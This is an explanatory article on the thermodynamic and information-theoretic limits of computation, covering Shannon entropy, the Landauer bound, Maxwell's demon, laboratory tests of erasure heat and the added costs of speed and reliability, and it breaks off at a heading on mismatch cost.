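# Physical and information-theoretic limits on computation and AI hardware

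## Entropy, information and the second law

Physical and information-theoretic limits on computation are bounds on how fast, efficiently and reliably any machine can store, move and transform information. The second law of thermodynamics requires some operations to release heat. Quantum mechanics and finite energy limit speed and memory, the speed of light delays every signal, and noise corrupts part of the information a signal carries. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd starts from the observation that computers are physical systems, so physical laws determine what they can do. These limits also apply to the processors, memories and links that train and run AI models.

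The concepts in this section come from thermodynamics, the nineteenth-century science of heat and work, and information theory, which followed in 1948. The connection between them is older than information theory. According to *Thermodynamics of Information* (Parrondo, 2023), James Clerk Maxwell showed in 1867 that what the second law forbids depends on what one knows about the molecules involved.

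### Bits, uncertainty and noisy copies

A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely alternatives is true. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) chose a logarithmic measure because it lets the capacities of separate storage devices be added. One two-position switch stores one bit. A row of N switches has 2ᴺ possible settings, and log₂ 2ᴺ = N, so the row stores N bits. The measure does not depend on meaning, so a love letter and a string of random characters can carry the same number of bits.

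Alternatives are rarely equally likely. An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a rare outcome is more informative than a common one. Shannon entropy is the average over all outcomes:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Shannon proved that this is the only formula, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three conditions. It must change continuously with the probabilities, and it must grow with the number of equally likely options. If one choice is split into two successive ones, the entropies of the stages, weighted by how often each stage occurs, must add up to the original entropy.

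If a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads carries 0.15 bits of information and tails 3.32 bits. The entropy is therefore 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a two-headed coin. A thousand tosses of the biased coin have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records, but nearly all the probability falls on roughly 2⁴⁶⁹ of them, so a good code can store a typical record in about 469 binary digits instead of 1,000.

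Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, so it depends on what the observer already knows. Shannon's example is a machine that calculates the digits of π. The digits look random, but their entropy is zero for someone who knows the program, because that person can predict every digit.

Mutual information measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another. If X is the original and Y is a copy, then

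I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after someone has read Y. Suppose a careless clerk copies the biased coin's results and writes down the wrong face 10% of the time, at random. When the copy shows heads, the original was heads with probability 0.988. When the copy shows tails, the odds are exactly even, because a true tails and a miscopied heads are equally common. Averaging the two cases leaves 0.26 bits of uncertainty out of the original 0.47. The copy carries only 0.21 bits per toss.

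That is a poor return for 90% accuracy. But a clerk who never looked at the coin and wrote "heads" every time would also be right 90% of the time, and would convey nothing. Counting correct symbols is simply the wrong measure. Shannon made the same point with a line that carries 1,000 fair binary digits per second and corrupts 1% of them. The naive answer is that 990 bits per second get through. The true figure is 919, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong, and resolving that uncertainty would take another 81 bits per second. (Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input can achieve.)

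Mutual information is symmetric, so the copy carries as much information about the coin as the coin does about the copy. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the two quantities are statistically independent.

### Temperature, entropy and the second law

In physics the uncertain quantity is the microscopic state of a system, meaning the position and momentum of every particle in it. A system that is equally likely to be in any of Ω states has entropy S = k ln Ω, where k is Boltzmann's constant. If the states have unequal probabilities p, the formula becomes S = −k Σ p ln p. This is Shannon's expression in different units, so one bit corresponds to k ln 2, or about 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin.

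Strictly, thermodynamic entropy is defined only at thermal equilibrium, when a body has a single temperature and no net flows of heat. Sagawa (2017) explains in *Second law, entropy production, and reversibility in thermodynamics of information* that, at equilibrium, thermodynamic entropy coincides with the Shannon entropy of the microscopic states. Away from equilibrium, only the Shannon entropy is defined.

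A body at temperature T that takes in a small amount of heat Q gains entropy Q/T, so a cold body gains more entropy per joule than a hot one. If one joule passes from a large body at 400 kelvin to another at 300 kelvin, the hot body loses 0.0025 joules per kelvin of entropy and the cold one gains 0.0033, so the total rises. Nobody observes the reverse flow, which would lower the total.

The thermal energy, kT, is the energy scale of random thermal motion. The official definition on BIPM's *SI unit* page fixes k at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, roughly the temperature of a warm room, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

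The second law generalizes the example of the two bodies. For a system that absorbs average heat Q from surroundings at temperature T,

ΔS − Q/T ≥ 0

The left side is the entropy production, which is the system's entropy change plus that of its surroundings. If a system's entropy falls, it must release at least T times the drop as heat.

The second law is statistical. Ten gas molecules in a box will all be in the left half about once in every thousand observations. With a hundred molecules, the chance is below one in 10³⁰. Small systems occasionally break the law by chance, but its inequality always holds for averages. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2023), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, stress that this modern version of the law covers systems far from equilibrium, including real computers, and applies both to a whole machine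 over a whole run and to one logic gate over one clock cycle.

The exact equations of motion preserve Shannon entropy, so the total entropy of a perfectly described system and its surroundings never rises. Parrondo attributes the increase described by the second law to information that an observer loses track of. As a system interacts with its surroundings, the two become correlated, and the surroundings take on a complicated microscopic arrangement. An observer who records only the average energy of the surroundings discards both the correlations and the arrangement. Neither loss can be negative, and together they equal the entropy production. The derivation assumes that the surroundings begin at equilibrium and uncorrelated with the system, which is a very safe assumption for a chip in a room.

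Equality holds when a process is quasi-static, meaning so slow that the system stays in equilibrium throughout. Slowness alone doesn't guarantee this. Sagawa gives the counterexample of a box with gas on one side of a partition. However slowly someone removes the partition, the gas expands freely into the empty side and the entropy production is positive.

Free energy turns the law into a statement about work, which is the energy that an engineer has to supply. It is defined as F = E − TS, where E is the average energy. Energy conservation requires that the work W done on the system plus the heat Q it absorbs equal its change in energy. Substituting that into the second law gives

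W ≥ ΔF

Halving the volume of an ideal gas at constant temperature shows why the entropy term matters. The gas's energy doesn't change, but each molecule has half as much space to occupy. This removes one bit of uncertainty per molecule, so the compression takes at least kT ln 2 of work per molecule. For a mole of gas (6 × 10²³ molecules) at 300 kelvin, that is about 1,700 joules.

### Why a memory has two kinds of entropy

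A computer's "0" is an enormous collection of physical states that the machine treats alike. A standard model of a bit is a particle that jitters in a landscape with two valleys and a high ridge between them. The bit is 0 when the particle is anywhere in the left valley and 1 when it is anywhere in the right. The particle moves around within its valley very quickly but almost never crosses the ridge, and this gap in timescales makes the device a memory. Parrondo applies the same description to the bits on a hard drive and to the four bases of DNA.

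The total entropy then splits exactly into two parts. Sagawa writes it as

S(physical) = S(logical) + S(internal)

where the logical part is uncertainty about which valley the particle occupies, and the internal part is the average uncertainty about the microscopic state within a valley. Imagine a memory cell in which each logical value comprises 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely microscopic states. If the stored value is known, the cell has 1,000 bits of entropy, all of it internal. If the value is the result of a fair coin toss, the cell has 1,001 bits. If it came from the biased coin above, the cell has 1,000.47.

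The second law limits only total entropy, so a memory cell's logical entropy can fall if entropy rises elsewhere. Suppose a circuit resets the cell to 0, whatever it held before. If the cell was equally likely to hold 0 or 1, its logical entropy falls from one bit to zero. Unless the cell's internal entropy rises to compensate, at least one bit of entropy must leave the cell as heat. The minimum heat is kT ln 2, the Landauer bound.

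### Operations and energies on one scale

AI engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A floating-point number is a binary version of scientific notation, with some binary digits (bits) for the exponent, which sets the number's size, and some for its significant digits. Its precision is the number of bits it occupies. The 16-bit format FP16 has 65,536 possible bit patterns, while the 4-bit format FP4 has 16. Lower precision means coarser rounding but fewer bits to store, move and multiply.

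Energy efficiency is measured in FLOP/J, or floating-point operations per joule. This equals FLOP/s per watt, since a watt is a joule per second. Comparisons in FLOP/J are fair only at equal precision, because an FP4 multiplication takes much less work than an FP16 one. No physical law fixes how many bits a floating-point operation must erase, so comparing a machine with the Landauer bound requires a separate assumption about that number.

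For comparison, ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, releases about 12 kT when water splits it, according to lecture notes from the Neher Lab (2018). BioNumbers, a reference collection of biological quantities, gives about 20 kT under the conditions inside a cell. A photon of visible light carries about 80 kT, according to the Neher Lab notes. A joule is the energy a 1-watt bulb uses in one second, according to NIST, the US standards institute.

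| Energy | Joules | Multiples of kT at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer bound, one random bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.69 |
| Thermal energy | 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| Splitting one ATP molecule | 5 to 8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 12 to 20 |
| Moving one electron through one volt | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 39 |
| One photon of visible light | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 80 |
| One joule | 1 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |

Changes that need about kT of energy or less constantly happen and reverse on their own, so anything meant to last needs an energy barrier well above kT. For example, Macmillan's textbook section *Covalent Bonds Are Much Stronger and More Stable Than Noncovalent Interactions* puts the energy of the weak attractions between molecules only somewhat above thermal energy, and that of the covalent bonds within them ten to a hundred times higher. At 25 °C, fewer than one ethane molecule in 10¹² has its central bond broken.

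### Kinds of limit, and which one binds

Some limits, such as those set by the second law and the speed of light, hold for every physical system. No invention will overcome them, and Lloyd cautions that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach them. Other limits hold only for one class of device. For example, a circuit that represents a 1 by a packet of electric charge, and dissipates the charge's energy at each change, must use a minimum amount of energy that a different circuit might avoid. Others come from cost or supply, such as the price of a chip or the power available at a site, and these can change within a few years.

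People can easily mistake a device limit for a universal one. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, gives an example from chip manufacturing. Diffraction blurs light, and a standard formula suggested that lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometers could not print details finer than about 69 nanometers. Manufacturers printed much finer details with the same light by distorting the stencil so that the blurred image came out right, and by changing the angle of illumination. These methods left diffraction unchanged but dropped the unstated assumption that the stencil should look like the picture. Markov concludes that understanding a limit's assumptions is a key to circumventing it, and that some limits are so loose that designers can ignore them.

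A limit can be real without affecting a system's performance. In optimization, a constraint is binding if the best available solution satisfies it "in equality", as the University of Lisbon's *Linear programming* (2019) notes put it, meaning that the solution uses all the constraint allows. The binding limit is the one a system reaches first, so only relaxing that limit would improve performance.

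A hypothetical machine has a 1,000-watt power supply and circuits that perform 10¹² floating-point operations per joule, so it has enough power for 10¹⁵ operations per second. Its memory delivers 2 × 10¹² bytes per second, and its program performs 100 operations on each byte, which limits it to 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Because memory is the tighter limit, more power would not increase output. Faster memory would increase output proportionally until it was five times as fast, when the two limits would be equal. Beyond that point, the machine would also need more power or more efficient circuits.

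The Landauer bound applies to this machine too. If each operation erased 100 random bits at 300 kelvin, the bound would allow about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations per second at 1,000 watts, more than ten million times what the memory allows. The circuits and the memory would both have to improve by many orders of magnitude before the bound limited the machine.

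## The minimum heat of erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that a computer must release heat when it discards information. Two decades later his colleague Charles Bennett used this idea to answer the much older question of whether someone who knew enough about a gas could violate the second law of thermodynamics.

### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

Kastner (2025), in *Maxwell's Demon*, quotes the letter in which Maxwell posed his thought experiment. Two vessels, A and B, hold gas at the same temperature, and a tiny being operates a weightless shutter over a hole between them. The being lets slow molecules pass from A to B and fast ones from B to A. A grows hotter and B colder, although the being has done no work. Maxwell added that people can't do this, "not being clever enough". Later writers named the being Maxwell's demon.

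In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to one molecule and one bit. His engine is a box that holds a single gas molecule and stays at temperature T. A cycle has four steps:

1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box, which traps the molecule in one half.
2. The demon finds out which half holds the molecule and records the answer, L or R.
3. The demon pushes a piston through the empty half up to the partition, which takes no work, and then removes the partition.
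4. The molecule strikes the piston again and again and drives it slowly back until the gas fills the box.

A single molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V. As the volume doubles in the last step, the molecule does work

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

The molecule doesn't cool, because heat from the walls replaces the energy it loses by doing work. The box ends the cycle in its original state, so the demon could repeat the cycle indefinitely and run a machine on the room's heat. The second law forbids this, so some step must produce at least k ln 2 of entropy that this account omits.

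For decades physicists thought the demon's measurement had to dissipate energy. Léon Brillouin pointed out in 1951 that a demon needs light to see a molecule, and each photon must have enough energy to stand out from the thermal glow of the surroundings. A photon of visible light carries over a hundred times the energy that the engine delivers per cycle. But this shows only that one way of measuring takes this much energy. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, explains why measurement in general need not dissipate any. The demon's memory starts blank. Recording the result turns "molecule left, memory blank" into "molecule left, memory L", and does the same for the right. Different starting states lead to different final states, so the step can run backwards and has no minimum heat.

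At the end of the cycle, the molecule roams the whole box again, but the memory still holds an L or an R, and the demon must blank it before reusing it. By Landauer's argument, blanking it uses up all the work the engine produced and releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. A demon with many blank memory cells could delay the erasure by writing each result in a fresh one, but only until the cells ran out. Bennett published this answer in 1982, and Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, credit Oliver Penrose with reaching it independently.

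The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton tried to design a demon that never explicitly erases anything. It runs one program if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right. Each program runs for only one value of the memory, so it can return the memory to L by a step suited to that value. Bennett replied that both programs then jump back to the same first instruction, which is still erasure because two distinct histories merge into one state.

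Most physicists accept Bennett's answer. Kastner belongs to a minority who still hold measurement responsible, in her case because of the quantum uncertainty principle.

### The bound, premise by premise

Landauer argued, as quoted in *Eaters of the lotus* (Norton, 2005), that resetting a large collection of bits in thermal equilibrium to 1 halves the number of states open to each bit. The entropy the bits lose must then appear elsewhere as heat, at least kT ln 2 per bit.

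This limit assumes, among other things, that the operation is many-to-one, meaning it sends both 0 and 1 to the same value. A NOT operation, which swaps 0 and 1, leaves the entropy unchanged and has no minimum heat.

The same procedure must also work for both inputs. In *The Connection between Logical and Thermodynamical Irreversibility*, Short, Ladyman and colleagues (2005) include this requirement in their definition of a machine that performs a logical operation. Without it, an operator could look at the cell, leave a 0 alone and slide a 1 across to 0, and neither action has a minimum heat output. But the operator's choice depends on a record of the bit, so the heat calculation must include that record.

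The second-law argument also assumes that the surroundings start in equilibrium at temperature T and uncorrelated with the memory. Bennett adds that the entropy could leave in another form, such as disorder in the arrangement of nearby matter, but in a computer it normally leaves as heat.

No other part of the machine may hold a record of the bit. If one does, the bit is correlated with the rest of the machine, and erasing it lowers the machine's total entropy by less than one bit.

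Finally, the kT ln 2 minimum requires 0 and 1 to have the same energy and the same internal entropy. *Improving the efficiency of finite-time memory erasure with potential barrier shaping* (2025) reports erasure using less than kT ln 2 of energy on average for memories with unequal valleys, even when the memory starts in equilibrium. Suppose, for example, that 0 comprises 2¹⁰⁰¹ microscopic states and 1 only 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A random bit then has 1,001.5 bits of total entropy and a reset cell has 1,001, so the minimum heat is half of kT ln 2. But whenever the machine later writes a 1, the cell's internal entropy falls by a bit, and over many writes and resets the average returns to kT ln 2 per bit.

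With these premises in place, except that the operation may now leave some uncertainty behind, the general result is

heat released ≥ kT ln 2 × (H before − H after)

where H is the Shannon entropy of the stored value in bits. For the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, H is 0.47 bits, so resetting a record of one toss takes at least 0.33 kT, or 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin.

The obvious procedure does not achieve this. If the memory is a one-molecule box with a partition, one can reset it by removing the partition, pressing the molecule into the left half with a piston and putting the partition back. That releases kT ln 2 every time, however biased the bit. Short and colleagues describe a variation. Before removing the partition, the operator pushes a piston into the right half until only a fraction v of that half remains. If the molecule was on the left, the piston meets no resistance,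 and the later compression releases only kT ln(1 + v). If the molecule was on the right, the two compressions together release kT ln(1 + 1/v). Setting v to 1/9 suits a bit that is 0 nine times out of ten:

| Procedure | Heat if bit is 0 | Heat if bit is 1 | Average, fair bit | Average, 90% zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reset | 0.69 kT | 0.69 kT | 0.69 kT | 0.69 kT |
| Reset with v = 1/9 | 0.11 kT | 2.30 kT | 1.20 kT | 0.33 kT |

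The adjusted procedure reaches the bound for the biased bit but does much worse than the plain one on a fair bit, so the designer has to know the statistics in advance. The table also shows that an individual reset can release less heat than kT ln 2. *Shakin' All Over* (Myrvold, 2020) proves the general trade-off for equivalent states: if the average heats for the two inputs are a and b in units of kT, then e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ cannot exceed 1. A designer can make either heat as small as desired, but only by making the other large.

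### Known bits, copied bits and random bits

If a bit is certain to be 1, its entropy is zero and the minimum heat of erasing it is also zero, because the operator can slide it across to 0. A plain reset of the same bit still releases kT ln 2. Bennett compares this to letting a gas leak into an empty chamber and then using work to compress it again. Ordinary computers typically waste heat this way. The input fully determines their intermediate results, so in principle those results are certain, but the circuits overwrite them with a procedure that would work for any value.

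Short and colleagues therefore count a bit as "known" only if the machine's memory holds a second record of it. A programmer being able to work out the value on paper doesn't count, because the circuit can't use that knowledge.

When the machine holds a copy of a bit, it can use the copy to erase the original. It subtracts the copy from the original, which turns the pair 00 into 00 and the pair 11 into 01. The two possible inputs give different outputs, so the operation is logically reversible and has no minimum heat. Erasing the last remaining copy releases at least kT ln 2 of heat.

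An imperfect copy partly reduces the minimum heat of erasing the original. The careless clerk's record of the biased coin left 0.26 bits of uncertainty about each toss. A machine that uses this record to erase the original must release at least 0.26 × kT ln 2 of heat per toss, compared with 0.47 × kT ln 2 without it. The difference of 0.21 bits is the mutual information between the record and the original.

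Generating a random bit is erasure in reverse. The machine starts with the molecule in the left half, moves a piston up to the partition from the right, removes the partition and lets the molecule push the piston back. Then it reinserts the partition. The cell now holds a random bit, and the machine has converted kT ln 2 of heat into work. Blank memory is therefore a kind of fuel, but a blank gigabyte (eight billion bits) could yield only 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules at 300 kelvin, enough to run a 1-watt bulb for 23 trillionths of a second.

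Erasing that random bit afterwards returns the heat to the surroundings and restores everything to its starting state. So erasing a random bit releases heat but need not increase total entropy, because it moves entropy from the memory to the surroundings. Total entropy rises when a machine applies the same procedure to a bit that was not random, because the surroundings gain entropy that the memory never had.

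### Measuring the heat

Nobody tested the bound for fifty years. The heat is far too small for ordinary instruments to detect, and testing became practical only when physicists found a way to measure it indirectly. Ken Sekimoto showed how to calculate the work done on a particle from its recorded path and the known forces on it. This calculation includes only the energy that the particle exchanges, and excludes the vastly larger amount used by the lasers, cameras and computers around it.

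Antoine Bérut and colleagues reported the first test in 2012. They held a glass bead two micrometers across in water with a laser that jumped rapidly between two spots, which gave the bead two valleys to rest in. To erase the bit, they weakened the barrier between the valleys, pushed the bead towards one of them and restored the barrier. As they lengthened the cycle, the average heat leveled off near kT ln 2. However, Jun and colleagues note that the laser could not fully control the shape of the valleys, so some erasures failed and the result needed a correction. A reset that works 95% of the time leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so its minimum heat is only 0.49 kT, compared with 0.69 kT for a reset that always works.

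Jun and colleagues avoided the problem with a feedback trap. A camera located a 200-nanometer fluorescent particle every 10 milliseconds, and a computer then set voltages that pushed the particle as a chosen energy landscape would have. The landscape existed only in software, so they could give it any shape. They used two valleys 5 micrometers apart with a barrier of 13 kT between them, high enough to prevent accidental crossings. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier, tilted the landscape to one side, raised the barrier and removed the tilt. Faster cycles took more work, so they extrapolated to infinitely slow ones and found an average work of 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, compared with the predicted 0.69 kT.

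The control experiment left out the tilt, so the particle ended in either valley at random and the number of possible states stayed at two. The work fell to 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Moving the barrier therefore took almost no work, and the work of erasure came from forcing two states into one. Single erasures sometimes took less than kT ln 2, and a few drew energy from the water, which is consistent with the limit because it applies to the average work.

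Gavrilov, Chétrite and Bechhoefer (2017), in *Direct measurement of nonequilibrium system entropy is consistent with Gibbs-Shannon form*, used a similar trap to test biased bits. When they lowered the barrier without any other preparation, the energy needed approached kT ln 2 regardless of the bias. When they first stretched the landscape to match the probabilities, much as the adjusted piston does, a bit with odds of one to two took 0.58 ± 0.07 kT, compared with the 0.64 kT predicted by Shannon's formula. The error bar is too wide for this result alone to rule out kT ln 2, which is about 0.69 kT. But results from a second method, which only partially erased a fair bit, followed the formula across the full range of probabilities with no adjustable parameters.

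In 2016, Jeongmin Hong and colleagues tested a more practical kind of memory, nanomagnets whose two directions of magnetization stand for 0 and 1. They reset the magnets with magnetic fields, tracked the magnetization with a laser and calculated the energy lost. The loss was 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, about 45% above the bound and within two standard deviations of it. This test is looser than the one with the feedback trap, but it extends the result to the kind of bit that hard drives use.

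### An erasure below the bound

*Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (Dago and Bellon, February 2026) reported erasures that took on average 78% of kT ln 2. The memory is a microscopic cantilever, a springy strip that vibrates about 1,270 times a second in air at room temperature. The bit is 0 when the strip bends left of center and 1 when it bends right. An electrode pulls the strip towards a resting point on one side, and a feedback circuit moves the resting point to the other side when the strip crosses the center. This creates two valleys in the strip's potential energy. To erase the bit, Dago and Bellon merge the valleys over one second, move the single valley to the left over the next second, and then restore the pair.

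When the circuit switched exactly at the center, erasing a bit took an average of kT ln 2 of work, as in other experiments. Dago and Bellon then delayed the switch until the strip had overshot the center by about a sixth of a nanometer. At that point the strip has more potential energy in the old valley than in the new one, so every switch removes a little energy. While the valleys were close together and crossings were frequent, this cooled the strip's motion below the temperature of the air, and the average work fell to 0.53 kT. Switching early added energy instead and raised the average work to about 0.9 kT.

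The premise about records elsewhere fails because the feedback circuit stores one. Near the center, the strip's position no longer determines which valley is active, so the circuit has to store which side the strip came from. That record is correlated with the bit, and the measured work doesn't include the work of erasing it. Dago and Bellon consider an extreme case in which the delay is very long. The strip would stay in its original valley until the circuit replaced the two valleys with a single one. The measured work would be zero, and erasing the circuit's record would take exactly kT ln 2 of work. They describe the circuit as a Maxwell's demon and conclude that the bound still holds when the circuit is included.

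### Norton's objections

Norton has disputed the theory behind the bound since the 1990s. He and Earman posed a dilemma for anyone who uses the bound to argue that Maxwell's demon must fail. If the argument assumes that the demon obeys the second law, it has already assumed that the demon fails. If it doesn't, it needs a new principle linking information to entropy, and independent grounds for believing that principle. Bennett concedes that they make this objection "with some justice", but maintains that the bound still shows where heat must be dissipated and corrects the common belief that every measurement or logic step must dissipate about kT.

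Short and colleagues accept the circularity, assuming the second law and deriving the bound from it. If a machine could reset random bits for less than kT ln 2 on average, using it as the memory of a Szilard engine would yield more work per cycle than the reset consumed. The pair could then turn heat into work indefinitely, which the second law forbids. This argument is enough to set a limit on hardware, since no engineer expects to build a chip that violates the second law. Myrvold assumes less, and derives a version of the second law that applies to averages from mechanics and the standard description of a body in thermal equilibrium.

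*Too Good to Be True* (Norton, 2026) raises a different objection, that the theory confuses two kinds of probability. A molecule free to move throughout a box visits both halves, so its probabilities describe its motion. When a molecule is locked in one half of a memory cell, "50% left" describes only someone's ignorance of its position, which has no thermodynamic entropy. On this view, erasure produces heat because removing the partition lets the molecule expand freely. Norton also writes that nobody has offered a procedure that erases a biased bit with less heat than a fair one.

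The charge mostly doesn't apply to the Szilard-engine proof, because the molecule's thermal motion determines which half it is in when the partition drops. The claim about biased bits is wrong. The adjusted piston is a counterexample, and Gavrilov and colleagues carried out a version of it. Norton reaches the opposite result because his calculation treats the final state, including the surroundings, as the same for both inputs, but the adjusted piston releases a different amount of heat for each.

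Norton also offers a direct counterexample, in which a device detects whether the molecule is on the right and, if so, shifts it to the left without dissipating heat. Ladyman and Robertson (2013), in *Landauer Defended*, reply that the bit is controlling its own reset, whereas a legitimate controlled operation needs a separate control bit that survives the operation. With a separate control bit, the device would be erasing a bit that has a surviving copy, which everyone agrees can be done without dissipating heat.

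The objection most relevant to hardware concerns thermal fluctuations. Norton argues that random motion can reverse any step of a molecular-scale process, so each step must produce entropy k ln(W₂/W₁), where W₂ and W₁ are the probabilities of finding the step completed and reversed, respectively. Odds of 999 to 1 would require 6.9 k per step, ten times the k ln 2 of erasure. Myrvold replies that, despite fluctuations, average dissipation can be made as close to zero as desired. The control experiment by Jun and colleagues supports this for the particle itself, but not for the equipment that controlled the timing of the process. If Norton is right, kT ln 2 is still a valid lower bound, but reliable erasure must release far more heat.

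## What speed, reliability and device design add to the minimum

The experiments that came close to kT ln 2 did so by running slowly. A useful memory must run faster, hold its data against thermal noise, and be built from parts that allow only some procedures, and each of these requirements adds heat. Wolpert and colleagues call the Landauer bound "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers" because reaching it requires a free choice of physical process.

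### Speed

Dragging a bead through water shows why moving faster produces more heat. Drag is proportional to speed, so moving the bead a distance d in a time τ takes a force of γd/τ, where γ is the friction coefficient. The work is therefore γd²/τ, which doubles when the time is halved.

Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, proved that erasure follows the same rule even if the operator can give the energy landscape any shape at any moment. For a bit stored in the position x of a particle, the least average work W satisfies

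ln 2 + Var(x)/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2Var(x)/(Dτ)

Var(x) is the variance of the starting position, roughly the square of half the distance between the valleys. D = kT/γ is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly thermal motion spreads the particle. The excess over ln 2 always scales as one over the duration. The two sides differ by a factor of four because a hurried operator can push the particle just over the boundary and let it settle later, instead of bringing it to the middle of the left valley. Pushing it half as far cuts the friction loss to a quarter.

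A bead half a micrometer wide in water has a diffusion coefficient D of about 1 square micrometer per second. If the two energy valleys that store the bit are 1 micrometer apart, erasing it in one second adds at most 0.5 kT to the minimum. Erasing it in a hundredth of a second adds between 12.5 and 50 kT. These figures are specific to this bead. With the same D, a device with states 10 nanometers apart could erase a bit 10,000 times faster while releasing the same heat.

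Earlier experimenters used sensible but unoptimized procedures. Proesmans and colleagues calculated that the excess work was 3.1 times the achievable minimum in the experiment by Jun and colleagues, 4.0 times in the one by Gavrilov and colleagues, and 5.7 times in the one by Bérut and colleagues.

The general form of the speed limit uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Oikawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Experimentally achieving minimal dissipation via thermodynamically optimal transport*, introduce it with a problem that Gaspard Monge posed in 1781, of moving a pile of sand into a new shape with the least effort. A plan gives every grain a destination. For each plan, square the distance each grain travels and average over the grains. The square root of the smallest average is the Wasserstein distance 𝒟. With probability in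 place of sand, the limit is

excess work ≥ γ𝒟²/τ

In the example above, half the probability moves 1 micrometer and half stays in place, so 𝒟² is 0.5 square micrometers and the excess for a one-second erasure is again 0.5 kT.

Oikawa and colleagues tested this with a half-micrometer silica bead and a laser beam that swept back and forth 16,000 times a second to create almost any energy landscape they wanted. They first shifted and squeezed the distribution of the bead's position. They reached the minimum work only when the distribution followed the shortest route at constant speed. Changing speed partway along the same route took more work. They then erased a bit with 98.4% success, and the work matched the finite-time minimum within the error bars. When they deliberately left some probability in the wrong valley, the work fell because less probability had to move.

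Charge in a circuit moves in whole electrons, so there is no smooth path to follow. *Thermodynamic Unification of Optimal Transport* (2022) extends the Wasserstein approach to systems that jump between separate states. Wolpert and colleagues give a simpler limit for such systems:

entropy production ≥ k (Σ|p₀ − p_τ|)² / 2A

The sum is over the sizes of the changes in the states' probabilities, and A is the average number of jumps during the operation. Resetting a fair bit changes two probabilities by one half each, so the sum is 1. If the bit jumps back and forth 100 times while the operator gradually shifts the odds, the limit is only 0.005 k. If the bit has time for just one jump on average, the limit is 0.5 k, compared with k ln 2, or about 0.69 k, for erasure itself.

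Erasing a bit may also require a minimum time. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, studied a bit stored as the presence or absence of one electron, and their result suggests a minimum of about ħ/kT, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. At 300 kelvin that is 25 femtoseconds, about 10,000 times shorter than one cycle of a 4-gigahertz clock.

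### Reliability

A stored bit sits in its valley until thermal motion throws it over the barrier. The chance that any one attempt succeeds is about e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. With f attempts per second, the chance of a flip within a time t is about t f e^(−E/kT), as long as that number is small. Keeping it below a tolerated error rate ε requires

E > kT ln(tf/ε)

de Vries, Schellenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium*, used this formula to design an archive meant to outlast humanity. They assumed a billion attempts per second and allowed one bit in 100,000 to flip, since error-correcting codes can comfortably repair that many. Storing data for a million years then takes a barrier of 63 kT, and a billion years takes 70 kT.

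A gigabyte of ordinary memory needs almost the same barrier. Keeping its eight billion bits for ten years with one expected flip in total requires an ε of about 10⁻¹⁰, which at the same attempt rate again gives a barrier of 63 kT. Each further tenfold cut in the error rate adds 2.3 kT, so extreme reliability needs a barrier only slightly higher than good reliability does. Both barriers are about 90 times the Landauer bound.

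Ordinary chips dissipate energy equal to the barrier's height every time they switch, but a device need not do so. The control experiment by Jun and colleagues showed that the barrier does not itself produce heat.

Reliability also conflicts with speed. *Designing the Optimal Bit* (2017) finds that a bit holds its value more reliably when friction is very low or very high, but also takes longer to erase.

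Circuits show the same exponential dependence. *Stochastic thermodynamic bounds on logical circuit operation* (2022) models a cell of static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory on processor chips. Voltages in the model are given in units of the thermal voltage, which is kT divided by the electron's charge, or 26 millivolts at room temperature. The average time before a bit flipped was about 100 nanoseconds with a supply of two thermal voltages and 20 milliseconds with a supply of five.

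A memory that no barrier can shield from noise has to repair itself continually. Tanabe (2026) derives the minimum heat for bits that noise flips at random and a repair mechanism flips back at a limited rate, in *Thermodynamic limits of information storage under persistent noise*. If repair can act ten times as fast as the noise, no code can preserve more than 0.59 bits of data per physical bit. At that speed, storing 0.5 bits per physical bit releases at least 2.6 kT from each physical bit in the average time between noise flips, for as long as the memory lasts. If repair can act a hundred times as fast as the noise, this minimum falls to 1.7 kT. Neither figure includes heat from the circuitry that works out which bits to repair, which in practice could easily be most of the total.

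Running at a regular pace also requires a minimum amount of entropy production. Wolpert and colleagues describe a bound for any system in a steady state, such as a molecular motor that turns at a constant average rate. The motor must produce entropy of at least 2k times the square of the average number of turns, divided by the variance of that number. If the standard deviation is 1% of the average, the minimum is 20,000 k. Oikawa and colleagues note that experiments often cannot reach bounds of this type, so the true minimum may be higher.

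### Mismatch cost

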